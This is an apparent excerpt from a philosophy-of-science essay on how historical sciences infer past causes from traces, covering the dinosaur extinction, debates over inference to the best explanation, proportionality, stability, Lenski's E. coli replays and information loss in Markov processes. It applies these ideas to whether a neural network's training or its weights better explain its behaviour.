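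Experiments lose much of their advantage when nobody can follow them up. In 1976 the Viking landers added a radioactive nutrient to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing microbes would. Heating a sample to 160°C beforehand prevented the reaction, which also suggested life. But when the landers added a second dose of nutrient, the soil did not release a new burst of gas. Nobody had expected this combination of results, and the landers could not carry out the further tests needed to interpret it.

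This is a good answer to Gee, whose argument would count an ambiguous experiment on Mars as science but not the study of dinosaurs. It does not show that historical scientists can answer every question, because that depends on how many traces survive and whether anyone can interpret them.

### From puzzling traces to a cause

Cleland divides historical research into two stages. First, researchers find puzzling traces and propose several rival events that could have caused them. They then search for a *smoking gun*, a further trace that one rival explains better than the others. Her fullest example, in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland, 2011), is the mass extinction about 66 million years ago that killed the dinosaurs and most other species.

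Before 1980, palaeontologists took seriously many possible causes of the dinosaurs' extinction, including disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanic eruptions and a meteorite. None had much more support than the rest. The geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a thin layer of clay that marks the end of the dinosaurs' fossil record, and wanted to know how long it had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteoritic dust delivers to the Earth at a steady rate. They found about 30 times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone on either side.

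Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in the mantle and in many asteroids. A meteorite could have brought the iridium from space, and volcanoes could have brought it up from the mantle, so the discovery favoured these two explanations over their rivals. In 1984 another team reported quartz grains from the same layer with a criss-cross pattern of fractures that only enormous pressure can produce. Geologists knew of such grains only from meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Together, the iridium and the quartz convinced most geologists that a huge meteorite had struck.

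Palaeontologists still doubted that the impact had caused the extinctions, because some fossils suggested that species were already dying out. Peter Ward looked for ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid, in the cliffs of northern Spain. The last ones he found lay ten metres below the clay, as if they had disappeared thousands of years before the impact. But a short distance up the coast in France, he found them right up to the clay. Other researchers found that pollen from flowering plants gave way abruptly at the clay to spores from ferns, which quickly colonise devastated land. Most palaeontologists then accepted that the extinctions had been sudden and worldwide.

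We can illustrate the first part of this reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose there were only four possible causes, which exclude one another and were equally likely at first. Suppose also that, given any one cause, finding iridium does not change the probability of finding fractured quartz.

| | Impact | Volcanoes | Disease | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
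| Probability of the iridium, given this cause | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of the quartz, given this cause | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of this cause, given the iridium | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Probability of this cause, given both traces | 0.995 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The iridium strongly supports an impact here even though an impact had only a one in five chance of producing it. To strongly support a hypothesis, a trace only needs to be much more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. This fits Cleland's claim that historical scientists seldom accept a hypothesis because it made successful predictions. Nobody could have confidently predicted the iridium, since the meteorite might have contained little of it or later geological processes might have dispersed it.

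The numbers fit less well with her remark that the iridium was not evidence against an epidemic and that scientists simply stopped discussing the idea. She is right that an epidemic and an impact could both have happened. But as rival explanations of the extinction, they share a fixed total probability, so evidence for one counts against the other. In the table, the probability of disease falls from 0.25 to 0.003.

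### When traces disappear

Derek Turner, another philosopher of science, objected in 2004 that we can infer little from Lewis's asymmetry about what scientists can find out. Lewis claimed only that the traces exist. They may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for anyone to read, and natural processes constantly destroy them. Scientists may then face *local underdetermination*, in which two particular hypotheses fit all the evidence anyone can obtain, although other questions in the same field have clear answers. Turner's example was the colour of dinosaurs. Bones fossilise, but pigment seemed not to, so the available evidence would have fitted a green dinosaur as well as a brown one.

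When an event leaves many traces, at least one is more likely to survive. If an event leaves 20 traces and each has an independent one in ten chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But traces often disappear together. For example, as the ocean floor slowly sinks back into the mantle, it takes any craters and everything around them with it.

In her 2011 reply, Cleland distinguishes processes that destroy information from those that only degrade it. Most geologists now connect the dinosaurs' extinction with a crater buried under a kilometre of younger rock, which was located by measuring small variations in gravity. Mary Schweitzer and her colleagues concluded that a *Tyrannosaurus* was female because its leg bone contained a layer like the one female birds develop shortly before they lay eggs. Later findings also undercut Turner's own example,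 the colour of dinosaurs. In 2008 researchers identified grains of the pigment melanin in a fossil feather, and in 2010, while Cleland's paper was under review, two teams worked out the colour patterns of feathered dinosaurs.

Turner underestimated what new instruments could do, but the loss of his best-known example does not refute his general point. Cleland concludes that scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun, but even if she is right, they may never find one. Better instruments also cannot recover information that a trace no longer contains, and theorems about information loss make this limit precise.

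Another of their disagreements gives Turner some support. The "snowball Earth" hypothesis is that ice covered the whole planet several times more than 550 million years ago. Some geologists expected such a freeze to stop sediment from forming, but in 2002 a team in Oman found layers of sediment among the glacial debris. Turner took this as a rare case in which scientists rejected a historical hypothesis because a prediction failed. Cleland answers that scientists kept the hypothesis because the prediction depended on many uncertain assumptions about the ancient climate. She seems to be right about how they responded, but if uncertain assumptions can protect a hypothesis from contrary evidence, they also make it harder to choose between rival hypotheses.

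Ben Jeffares (2008) argued that historical scientists also need *regularities* that link kinds of events to kinds of traces. Archaeologists, for example, have compared the marks dogs leave when gnawing bones with those people leave when butchering animals with simple tools. Without such a comparison, they could infer little from a scratched bone about who ate the meat. Cleland replies that historical scientists use such regularities to interpret traces but are not trying to discover them. She adds that these regularities rarely connect a distant cause directly with its present traces, since the marks wear away and may be impossible to tell apart after tens of millions of years.

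Her own example relies heavily on such tools. The fractured quartz favoured an impact over volcanoes only because fieldwork had failed to confirm that violent eruptions produce such quartz too. A regularity can also be useful without covering the whole period, because we can combine what we know about what impacts do to quartz with what we know about what happens to quartz in clay over millions of years.

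In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), Adrian Currie criticised philosophers for treating traces as the only evidence about the past. Past events depended on one another, so evidence of one can be evidence of another that left no trace of its own. For example, if soot in the clay shows that forests burned around the world, we can infer that many plant-eating animals starved, even in places where no bones survive. Such inferences usually weaken with each step, for the same reason that the effect of the training history in the worked example was smaller than the effect at either step.

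Currie (2021), in *Stepping forwards by looking back*, notes that the debate has focused on information lost over geological time. He draws on Sabina Leonelli's distinction between the time of the phenomena and the time of the data, and the time of the data can matter just as much. A fossil may survive for millions of years and then lose much of its value as evidence because its collector did not record which layer of rock it came from.

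### Whether explaining the evidence is itself evidence

Cleland holds that scientists accept a hypothesis about the past because it explains the traces better than its rivals do. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. But the calculation in the table uses only the starting probabilities and the probability of each trace given each cause, with no judgment about which hypothesis would explain the traces.

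William Roche and Elliott Sober think that explanation has nothing to add. As Roche and Sober put it in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013),

P(hypothesis | observation and X) = P(hypothesis | observation),

where X is the claim that the hypothesis would explain the observation if both were true.

Roche and Sober's main example concerns a man called Joe. Suppose that in a large random sample of people over 50, 30% smoked heavily before that age, but among those who later developed lung cancer, 70% did. Joe, who is over 50 but was not in the sample, has developed lung cancer, so we should raise the probability that he smoked heavily from about 0.3 to about 0.7. Roche and Sober say the probability should stay at 0.7 when we then learn that heavy smoking, if he did smoke heavily, would explain his cancer, because this does not change the proportion of lung cancer patients who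 smoked heavily. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and the cancer. In that case smoking would not explain the cancer, but the same figures would still be the best evidence of whether Joe smoked heavily.

The equation has the same form as the one for training runs, but here the observation screens off a fact about explanation rather than a cause. Roche and Sober do not deny that smoking explains cancer. They point out that evidence works in both directions while explanation works in only one. Smoking is evidence of later cancer and cancer is evidence of earlier smoking, but the cancer doesn't explain the smoking. Their thesis therefore doesn't support the view that screened-off causes do not explain their effects.

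Roche and Sober also accept that a screened-off fact can still be evidence, which might seem to undermine their use of screening off as a test. In *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014), they answer that supporters of inference to the best explanation consider explanation a basic source of support, not just something that accompanies one. If people in red vests answered questions correctly more often than others, a red vest would be evidence of a correct answer, but nobody would base a theory of reasoning on that correlation.

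In *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, Climenhaga (2017) argues that the thesis fails even in cases like Joe's. If nothing connected smoking with cancer, the pattern in the sample would be a fluke, and we would have no reason to expect it to hold for Joe. Learning that smoking causes cancer rules out the fluke, so it should make us more confident that Joe smoked. In *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, Roche and Sober reply that patterns can be reliable without any such connection. If bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for 200 years, high prices will go with high water in sample after sample of days, although neither affects the other.

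Climenhaga seems right about samples in which a fluke is a real possibility, but the effect is tiny in large ones. If the chance of a fluke is 1%, ruling it out raises the probability that Joe smoked from about 0.696 to 0.7. Climenhaga says the difference shrinks as the sample grows. But historical scientists seldom have large samples, especially of events as rare as mass extinctions.

McCain and Poston argue in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations* that explanation can make a probability more *resilient*, meaning less likely to change when new evidence arrives. In their example, Tom and Sally draw five red and five blue balls from an urn of a thousand. Only Sally knows that the balls are of a kind that would explode if the urn held unequal numbers of each colour. If the next ten balls are all blue, Tom should revise his estimate and Sally should not. Roche and Sober answer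 that Sally's estimate is resilient only because of what she knows about the balls, and that it makes no difference that this knowledge also explains the equal numbers. The example seems unable to show otherwise, because the same fact both steadies Sally's estimate and provides the explanation.

Marc Lange offered a different kind of counterexample in 2017. A thief has stolen a jewel from a safe, and the police find a single blond hair inside. Jones, one of the suspects, is blond. Lange thinks we should suspect Jones more once we learn that his guilt would explain the hair's colour, because this removes some of the doubt about whether the thief left the hair. Roche and Sober object in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge* (2019) that this rules out the possibility that Jones is guilty but the hair is not his, and ruling out a way for Jones to be guilty need not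 make his guilt more likely. They also limit their thesis to "many realistic cases" in which we have data about frequencies, so even a convincing version of the robbery would not refute it.

Lange (2023) later raises a deeper objection in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*. He grants that once we have the frequencies, learning that smoking would explain Joe's cancer changes nothing. But he says we rely on the frequencies only because we assume that whatever causes people in the sample to smoke or not also acts on Joe. If Joe were an extraterrestrial in a distant galaxy, figures about humans would be no guide to whether he smokes. So we already draw on beliefs about what could explain Joe's smoking when we decide to use the 70% figure.

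Lange's point applies even more clearly to the extinction. Geologists had no record of many past extinctions from which to calculate how often each cause leaves fractured quartz, so they had to judge the probabilities partly from what they knew about how impacts and eruptions work. This causal knowledge provides the numbers in the table. Once we have those numbers, Roche and Sober are right that we should not raise a hypothesis's probability further for explaining the traces. Cleland's method does not require this further increase. She suspected in 2002 that probability theory could reconstruct both of her patterns of reasoning. Cabrera, in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, likewise argues that inference to the best explanation could be compatible with probability theory even if Roche and Sober's thesis is true.

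A conflict could still arise over common causes. Cleland thinks scientists should prefer them by default when traces coincide in a surprising way. For example, all known life builds its proteins from roughly the same 20 amino acids, although more than a hundred exist, and biologists infer a common ancestor. Roche and Sober describe a patient with chest inflammation and a facial rash. Lupus would explain both symptoms, and so would flu together with a rare condition called Bloom's disease. If 9% of people with these two symptoms have lupus and 9% have the other combination, we should not favour lupus just because it is one cause instead of two.

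Cleland can accept that verdict, because she sets her preference aside when there is specific evidence about the case, such as these frequencies. For example, palaeontologists studying the extinctions at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, first looked for a single cause of what seemed to be one long event. Better dating and more fossils then revealed two waves of extinction about ten million years apart, so they began to look for a separate cause for each.

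## Which description of a cause fits its effect

Even when we know what happened, we have to decide how much of it belongs in an explanation. We can explain the dinosaurs' extinction by saying that a huge meteorite struck the Earth, or we can add the meteorite's exact mass, speed and composition. Most of that detail seems unnecessary, because a slightly heavier meteorite would have killed the dinosaurs too. Proportionality requires an explanation to include as much detail as the effect depends on, and no more. If a network's weights met this requirement and its training did not, we would have a reason, independent of Salmon's rule, to end the explanation at the weights.

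### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon that pecks only at red. She pecks when someone shows her a scarlet target. We could say she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet, and "red" seems the better answer.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo explains this with his own version of screening off. A possible cause c screens off another, d, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had c occurred without d. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet, so being red screens off being scarlet. She wouldn't have pecked if it had been coloured without being red, so being coloured doesn't screen off being red. Yablo requires that a cause screen off every more specific version of itself and that no vaguer version screen it off. "Red" meets both conditions,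 while "scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is too vague.

Salmon defined screening off by frequencies in a class of cases. Yablo's version depends on what would have happened if things had been different, so we can apply it to a single event. He wanted to show that a pain can make someone wince even though a brain state underlies the pain. If the person would still have winced with a slightly different brain state underlying the same pain, the pain fits the wince better than the exact brain state does.

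Philosophers disagree about whether "scarlet" is a false answer or only a worse one. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo considers it false, but Woodward reads him as not requiring proportionality for truth. Woodward himself considers the answer true but incomplete. This seems right, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped Sophie from pecking.

### Comparing earlier and later causes

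A network's weights screen off its training by Yablo's definition, because the network would have behaved the same way with those weights even if it had been trained differently. But Yablo uses this definition only to compare more and less specific versions of one cause, and the training is not a version of the weights.

Yablo calls the unrestricted requirement *superproportionality*. Under it, a cause would have to screen off every other candidate, and no other candidate could screen it off. He finds the materials for the following argument in Bertrand Russell's "On the Notion of Cause". An earlier event can bring about a later one only through some event in between. Without the middle event, the earlier one would not have led to the later one, and given the middle event, it makes no difference whether the earlier one occurred. So the earlier event is not a cause, and all causes are simultaneous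 with their effects. Russell wanted to discredit the notion of cause, but Yablo thinks the argument discredits superproportionality instead, since nobody supposes that a belief has no effects just because later events screen it off.

Superproportionality would also leave many effects with no cause at all. Suppose that for any two candidates, it is an even chance whether each screens off the other. Two candidates then eliminate each other half the time. With three candidates, the chance that none survives is about 81%, and with five it is 98%. (Yablo gives 56% for two candidates because his formula treats their eliminations as independent, although at most one of them can survive.)

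Yablo's argument is about causation, and someone who wants to end the explanation at the weights can agree that training is a cause. But the pigeon example doesn't support ending it there. Red and scarlet are features of one target at one time, so our preference for "red" gives no reason to think that later causes fit an effect better than earlier ones.

### Explanations that are too narrow or nearly empty

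Woodward adapted proportionality to his own theory. In 2010 he proposed that a good explanation gives accurate information about the conditions under which each possible state of the effect would occur, and does not distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same effect. He later revised this proposal because of two counterexamples.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, considers the explanation that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet and not cyan. This explanation mentions only two colours, but it is accurate and the two colours lead to different behaviour, so it meets Woodward's condition just as well as an explanation that cites red does. Franklin-Hall argues that we can construct an equally narrow explanation of almost any event by pairing its exact cause with some exact alternative.

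The other counterexample comes from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y is a function of X that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. The difference between 3 and 22 has no effect on Y, so Woodward's condition counts against an explanation that distinguishes them. But if X is 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused Y to be 6. Shapiro and Sober were attacking the view that causes must be proportional to their effects, and Woodward accepted that his own condition had the same fault.

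His revised condition is his general standard of preferring explanations that show more fully what the effect depends on. An explanation can fall short by implying a false dependence or omitting a real one. The scarlet–cyan explanation omits what Sophie would have done with a maroon or green target. Shapiro and Sober's formula omits no dependence, so it meets the condition.

The revised condition no longer counts against extra detail. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, describes a 32-pound picture falling from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. Yablo's test favours explaining the fall by saying that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock thinks we can equally well cite its exact weight, together with the rule that the hook drops anything over 20 pounds. The exact weight also helps to explain what it costs to ship the picture and whether anyone can lift it, while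 "more than 20 pounds" is useful only for the hook. Woodward largely agreed, but still thinks it matters that we needn't give more detail than the effect depends on.

Franklin-Hall also objects that demanding completeness leads to nearly empty explanations. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her brain. It would therefore be more complete to explain her peck by saying that she saw a red target, or someone fed her, tickled her or stimulated her brain, since this covers more ways of producing a peck than "she saw a red target". Likewise, ecologists may explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers. A more complete explanation would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows. No scientist would offer this, because it gives so little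 information about what happened.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the long answers leave out information about how the effect could have been prevented. If Sophie pecked because the target was red, we can infer that changing only its colour would have prevented the peck. We can't infer this from the long answer, because someone might have been tickling her at the time. The scarlet–cyan explanation has no such advantage over "red", since we could already learn everything it offers from "red". Woodward himself replies that colour, food and tickling should be separate variables, because an experimenter can change each without changing the others. A blindfold would stop Sophie from responding to colour but not to tickling, and we can't represent this if we combine them into one variable.

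These replies work against lists of unrelated causes, but an explanation can be too general without being a list. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, points out that "he drank some poison" seems no better as an explanation of Socrates' death than "he drank hemlock", although other poisons would also have killed him. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, answers a similar objection by saying that the best-fitting cause depends on which alternatives are relevant. If Socrates' only alternative to drinking hemlock was to drink no poison, "hemlock" fits his death exactly. Similarly, if a local factory makes paint only in scarlet and cyan, the scarlet–cyan explanation of Sophie's peck leaves nothing out.

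### Coarse facts about training and weights

None of these philosophers was comparing a network's training with its weights. Franklin-Hall sets aside comparisons between earlier and later causes because such causes are separate variables, not two descriptions of one thing. But we can extend these philosophers' ideas to a causal chain by asking how much detail the description of each stage needs, and then which description shows more of what the behaviour depends on.

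A complete list of a network's weights is too specific in Yablo's sense. Changing the last digit of one weight would rarely change the network's answer to a question, so many other lists would have given the same answer. A complete training record is too specific as well, because swapping two unrelated examples would usually make no difference to that answer. Hitchcock's defence of the picture's exact weight helps only a little here, because readers can't tell from a list of a billion numbers alone what the answer depends on.

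A vaguer description can fit better, as long as it isn't empty. If "type 1 weights" just means weights that give the false answer 80% of the time, the description fits perfectly but explains very little. Molière mocked doctors for this kind of explanation when they said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. To explain the answer, we have to describe the weights another way, such as by what a particular group of them computes.

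Suppose a developer trains 200 networks with different random starting weights. The training data for half of them, chosen at random, includes a set of news articles that state a false claim. Researchers study one network that repeats the claim and find the group of weights that stores it. They find the same arrangement in 39 other networks, all of which were trained on the articles and repeat the claim. The remaining networks that repeat it store it in ways that nobody can yet describe.

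| Networks | Number | Number that repeat the claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the articles | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Not trained on the articles | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| With the known arrangement of weights | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Without the known arrangement | 160 | 60 | 37.5% |

The articles explain better than the known arrangement why some of these networks repeat the claim and others don't. The arrangement accounts for only 40 of the 100 false answers. It is still a good explanation of why one of those 40 networks gave its false answer, if disabling the arrangement would have prevented that answer.

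The weights of the other networks may have nothing in common that anyone can state simply, apart from where they came from and what they do. Yablo borrows a similar example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as wanting to get onto that roof, and Quine thought that no manageable anatomical description could pick out exactly those states. We group them by their relation to something outside the cat. In the same way, we might group the weights by their relation to the articles. If researchers later discovered an internal feature that all 100 networks share, that feature would fit the effect better than the articles do, because it would also cover the five networks that never saw the articles.

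In other cases, a coarse fact about the training fits worse. Suppose another 100 networks were all trained on the articles, and their random starting weights determined which ones repeat the claim. Fifty do, and 48 of those have a strong connection between two parts of the network, compared with only 2 of the other 50. The articles can't explain the difference, because every network was trained on them. If weakening the connection stops a network from repeating the claim, the connection explains the difference much better. The developer could instead list all the starting weights that led to the false answer, but that would resemble Franklin-Hall's list of ways to make a pigeon peck.

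A good fit is not enough to show that something is a cause. The same survey of the debate describes a coin that makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. The sound depends on the coin's size and shape, but its value correlates with them so reliably that it fits the sound nearly as well. Similarly, if all the false articles came from one publisher, "trained on that publisher's articles" would fit the false answer, although the publisher's name might have had no effect. The developer could test this by changing the name in the articles and retraining the networks.

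### Stability

Since the better-fitting description can come from either stage, someone who always prefers the weights needs another reason. One possibility is *stability*, the extent to which a causal relationship holds when background conditions change. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, give the example of Mary, who has a gene that makes people take risks and went bungee-jumping yesterday. The gene leads to bungee-jumping only in people who can afford it and live near somewhere that offers it, but to risk-taking of some kind in many more circumstances. We therefore explain Mary's behaviour better by describing it as risk-taking.

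In a causal chain, a later cause usually has a more stable link to the effect than an earlier one does. Pregnancy can cause thrombosis (blood clots in the veins), which can cause a pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lungs). Whenever pregnancy leads to an embolism in this way, thrombosis does too. But thrombosis also leads to embolisms when smoking or birth control pills caused the clots. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that if A affects C only through B, and other things can also cause B, the link from B to C typically holds in a wider range of circumstances than the link from A to C.

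Training usually has the same disadvantage. The articles make a network repeat the claim only if training stores the claim in the weights and the weights produce it when someone asks. The first step might fail if the network were too small to remember the claim, or if a later round of training corrected it. Neither problem would matter for a network that already had the final weights. A filter on the output could break the link to the answer from either the articles or the weights.

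This is a good reason to cite the weights when we want to know how a finished network will behave in new conditions, but it holds only if the training works entirely through the state we cite. The arrangement of weights in the first example doesn't meet that condition, since 55 networks saw the articles and repeated the claim without having that arrangement. The link from the training might also be more stable than the link from the arrangement, because the articles could have the same effect on networks of many sizes and designs, whereas copying the arrangement into a network with a different design might do nothing.

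Even where the weights are more stable, the training can still explain the behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues treat stability as making one explanation better than another. A minimally adequate explanation need only hold in some circumstances, including the actual ones. We can also make an explanation more stable by stating a condition it depends on. High cholesterol causes heart disease only if the cholesterol is low-density, so it is better to say that low-density cholesterol causes it. Likewise, we could say that the network repeats the claim because it saw the articles and no later training corrected them.

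### Histories that make no difference

We may also leave out a history because any other history would have led to the same result. In 1983, Sober called these *equilibrium explanations*. His example is a population with two types of organism, each of which has more offspring than the other when it is in the minority. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* sets out the example in detail.

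To see how this works, let p be the share of type A, and suppose that members of A have 2 − p offspring on average and members of B have 1 + p. The share of A in the next generation is then

p(2 − p) / (1 + 2p − 2p²).

If half the population is type A, that share stays the same. A population that starts with 10% A has about 49% after ten generations, and one that starts with 90% has about 51%. Unless the population starts with only one type, it approaches an even split. We can therefore explain why the two types are now equally common without knowing how common they were at first.

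Sober concluded that such an explanation isn't causal, because it doesn't identify the events that actually produced the result. Pendergraft argues that it is causal, and that we should stop requiring causal explanations to describe the actual sequence of causes. On either view, the starting share doesn't help to explain the even split. But a population may reach some equilibria only from a limited range of starting points, and the narrower the range, the more an explanation has to include about where the population began.

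This is very different from screening off. In the worked example, the history makes no difference once we fix the weights, but history 1 still makes the false answer about three times as likely as history 2 does. In Sober's population, the starting share makes no difference to the final balance even when we fix nothing else. (Woodward's conditional irrelevance doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to variables that matter in the first place.)

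One part of a training history can be irrelevant to the result while another part matters. When gradient descent with small enough steps is used to fit a straight line to scattered points, it normally arrives at the same line wherever it starts, so the points help explain the result but the starting line doesn't. In large networks, many different sets of weights can fit the training data about equally well, so the starting weights may matter too.

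We usually can't tell from the final state whether a different history would have produced it. The most direct way to find out is to rerun the process from different points.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Biologists have done this with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations from the same strain, and researchers have kept them growing in identical conditions ever since. Besides glucose, their food contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that cells in one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had done so.

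In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether the ability required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any of the populations, or a more ordinary mutation that works only in cells with certain earlier mutations. The laboratory had regularly frozen samples of the bacteria, so the researchers could revive cells from different generations of the population and let them evolve again. If the ability required only a rare mutation, cells from early and late generations should have been equally likely to evolve it.

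The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain or 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. Cells from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. They concluded that by generation 20,000 at least one mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve, although citrate users did not appear until about generation 31,500.

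The population's history therefore made a difference, and it would be wrong to explain citrate use as something all twelve populations were bound to reach in that time. But as far as the results show, the history mattered because it determined which genes the later cells had. The researchers compared cells that had different genes because they came from different stages of the history. They did not show that ancestry matters among cells with the same genes in the same conditions, so the experiment is not a counterexample to screening off.

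Biologists use "contingency" in two senses. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes an event that is merely unlikely from one that depends on an earlier event and is quite likely once that event has happened. The replays show that citrate use depended on earlier mutations, but it remained rare even among the later cells, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

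Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question what the long wait shows about contingency. In 2016 their group had reported that some strains of *E. coli* evolve citrate use within 100 generations when the conditions select for it directly. This is consistent with the replays, which showed that later cells were more likely to evolve the ability, not that earlier cells couldn't. But it suggests that the importance of the earlier mutations depends on how researchers select for citrate use, and a biologist explaining the 2016 results might have little reason to mention those mutations.

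## How much a later state retains of its past

Lenski's laboratory could study what earlier generations had contributed to citrate use because it had frozen samples of them. Usually only the latest state survives. If that state preserved its whole history, anyone who fully understood it would also know the history, and arguing over whether the history adds anything might seem pointless. But an explanation that stopped at a state preserving very little would leave out facts that nobody could recover from that state. Cleland and Turner disagreed about how often scientists can find traces of the past. Information theory provides a way to measure how much can be learned about the past from the present.

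### Measuring information

The *mutual information* between two variables X and Y is the amount we learn about one of them, on average, by observing the other. If each has a list of separate possible values, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum covers every pair of values. The result is in bits, where one bit is what we learn from a fair coin toss. It is zero when X and Y are independent and positive otherwise, and swapping X and Y doesn't change it.

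In the worked example, the two histories are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty about which one occurred is one bit. Learning the type of weights reduces it to 0.60 bits on average, so the weights provide 0.40 bits of information about the history.

| Variables | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| History and weights | 0.40 bits |
| Weights and behaviour | 0.39 bits |
| History and behaviour | 0.18 bits |

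If a later state S screens off an earlier state H from an effect E, then by the *data processing inequality*, H and E share no more information than H shares with S or S shares with E. In symbols, I(H;E) ≤ I(H;S) and I(H;E) ≤ I(S;E). Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, add that some information is lost unless S is perfectly correlated with H or E, or independent of them.

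If a network's answers depend on its training only through its weights, the inequality implies that no series of questions can reveal more about the training than the weights contain. The answers may still be more useful in practice, because people can read answers but mostly can't read weights.

### Long chains

Each extra link in a chain can only lose information about the start. The *Markov chain convergence theorem* describes where this leads for a system with a finite number of states that meets four conditions:

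1. **Constant transition probabilities.** The chance of moving from one given state to another never changes.
2. **Irreducibility.** The system can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not in one step.
3. **Aperiodicity.** The system doesn't cycle through its states on a fixed schedule. It is enough that it can always stay where it is for another step.
4. **The Markov property.** The present state screens off everything earlier from the future.

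The mutual information between past and present then approaches zero as the time between them grows, and it does so exponentially fast.

Sober and Steel give an example of a single step. A system is always in state 0 or state 1. If it was in state 0 earlier, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.96. If it was in state 1 earlier, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.02. Suppose we find it in state 0. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of this observation if the earlier state was 0, divided by its probability if the earlier state was 1, which is 0.96 / 0.02 = 48. The statistician Richard Royall suggested 8 as the threshold for strong evidence, so this is very strong evidence for an earlier 0 over an earlier 1. But the earlier state may still more probably have been 1. If only one system in a hundred started in state 0, only about a third of those now in state 0 started there.

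The evidence weakens if the system keeps changing in the same way. The ratio is below 8 after six such steps and 1.14 after 50.

The theorem does not show that a network forgets its early training. Developers often reduce the step size during a run, which breaks the first condition, and every run stops after a finite time.

Information can also disappear without any chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could calculate the whole past and future from them. Sober and Steel point out that determinism alone would not let it calculate the past. If two different pasts lead to the same present, we could not work out which one occurred, even with perfect knowledge of the present and the laws. Laplace's intellect therefore also needs laws that are *one-to-one*, meaning that different pasts always lead to different presents.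 Fitting a straight line by gradient descent is normally not one-to-one, so the starting line cannot be recovered from the fitted one.

*Temporally Asymmetric Inference in a Markov Process* (Sober 1991) describes a model in which inferring the past requires less information than predicting the future. The present state favours one hypothesis about the past over another whatever the model's exact probabilities are, but we need to know more about those probabilities to say how probable a future state is. In the two-state example, finding the system in state 0 favours the hypothesis that it was in state 0 earlier, as long as state 0 is more likely than state 1 to lead to state 0. We need the actual probabilities, 0.96 and 0.02, only to say how strong the evidence is.

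### Five ways for a trait to take over

How fast information about the past disappears depends on the process. Sober and Steel compare several kinds of evolution using a model by the statistician Patrick Moran. A population has N members, each with trait A or trait B. At each step, one member produces a copy of itself and one member dies, so the number of members with trait A rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. The current number screens off all earlier numbers from future ones.

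Suppose that every member of a population now has trait A. Sober and Steel ask how strongly this favours the hypothesis that i members had it at some time in the distant past over the hypothesis that only j did, where i is greater than j.

Without mutation, a population that reaches 100% A or 100% B stays there forever. This breaks the irreducibility condition, so some information about the past survives even after unlimited time. If neither trait has an advantage, which biologists call *drift*, each original member is equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone. If i of the N original members have trait A, then A takes over with probability i/N, and the likelihood ratio between starting counts of i and j is i/j. For example, a population is ten times as likely to end up all A if it started at 50% A as if it started at 5%.

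If members with trait B are c times as fit as those with trait A, the ratio becomes

(1 − cⁱ) / (1 − cʲ).

Fitness may also depend on how common a trait is, with selection favouring either the majority trait or the minority trait. The next table gives the ratio for a population of 20, comparing an earlier state in which ten members had trait A with one in which five did. A trait's fitness is proportional to its own share of the population in one frequency-dependent case, and to the other trait's share in the second.

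| Process by which everyone came to have A | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Selection for the majority trait | 52 |
| Selection against A (B is 10% fitter) | 2.6 |
| Drift | 2 |
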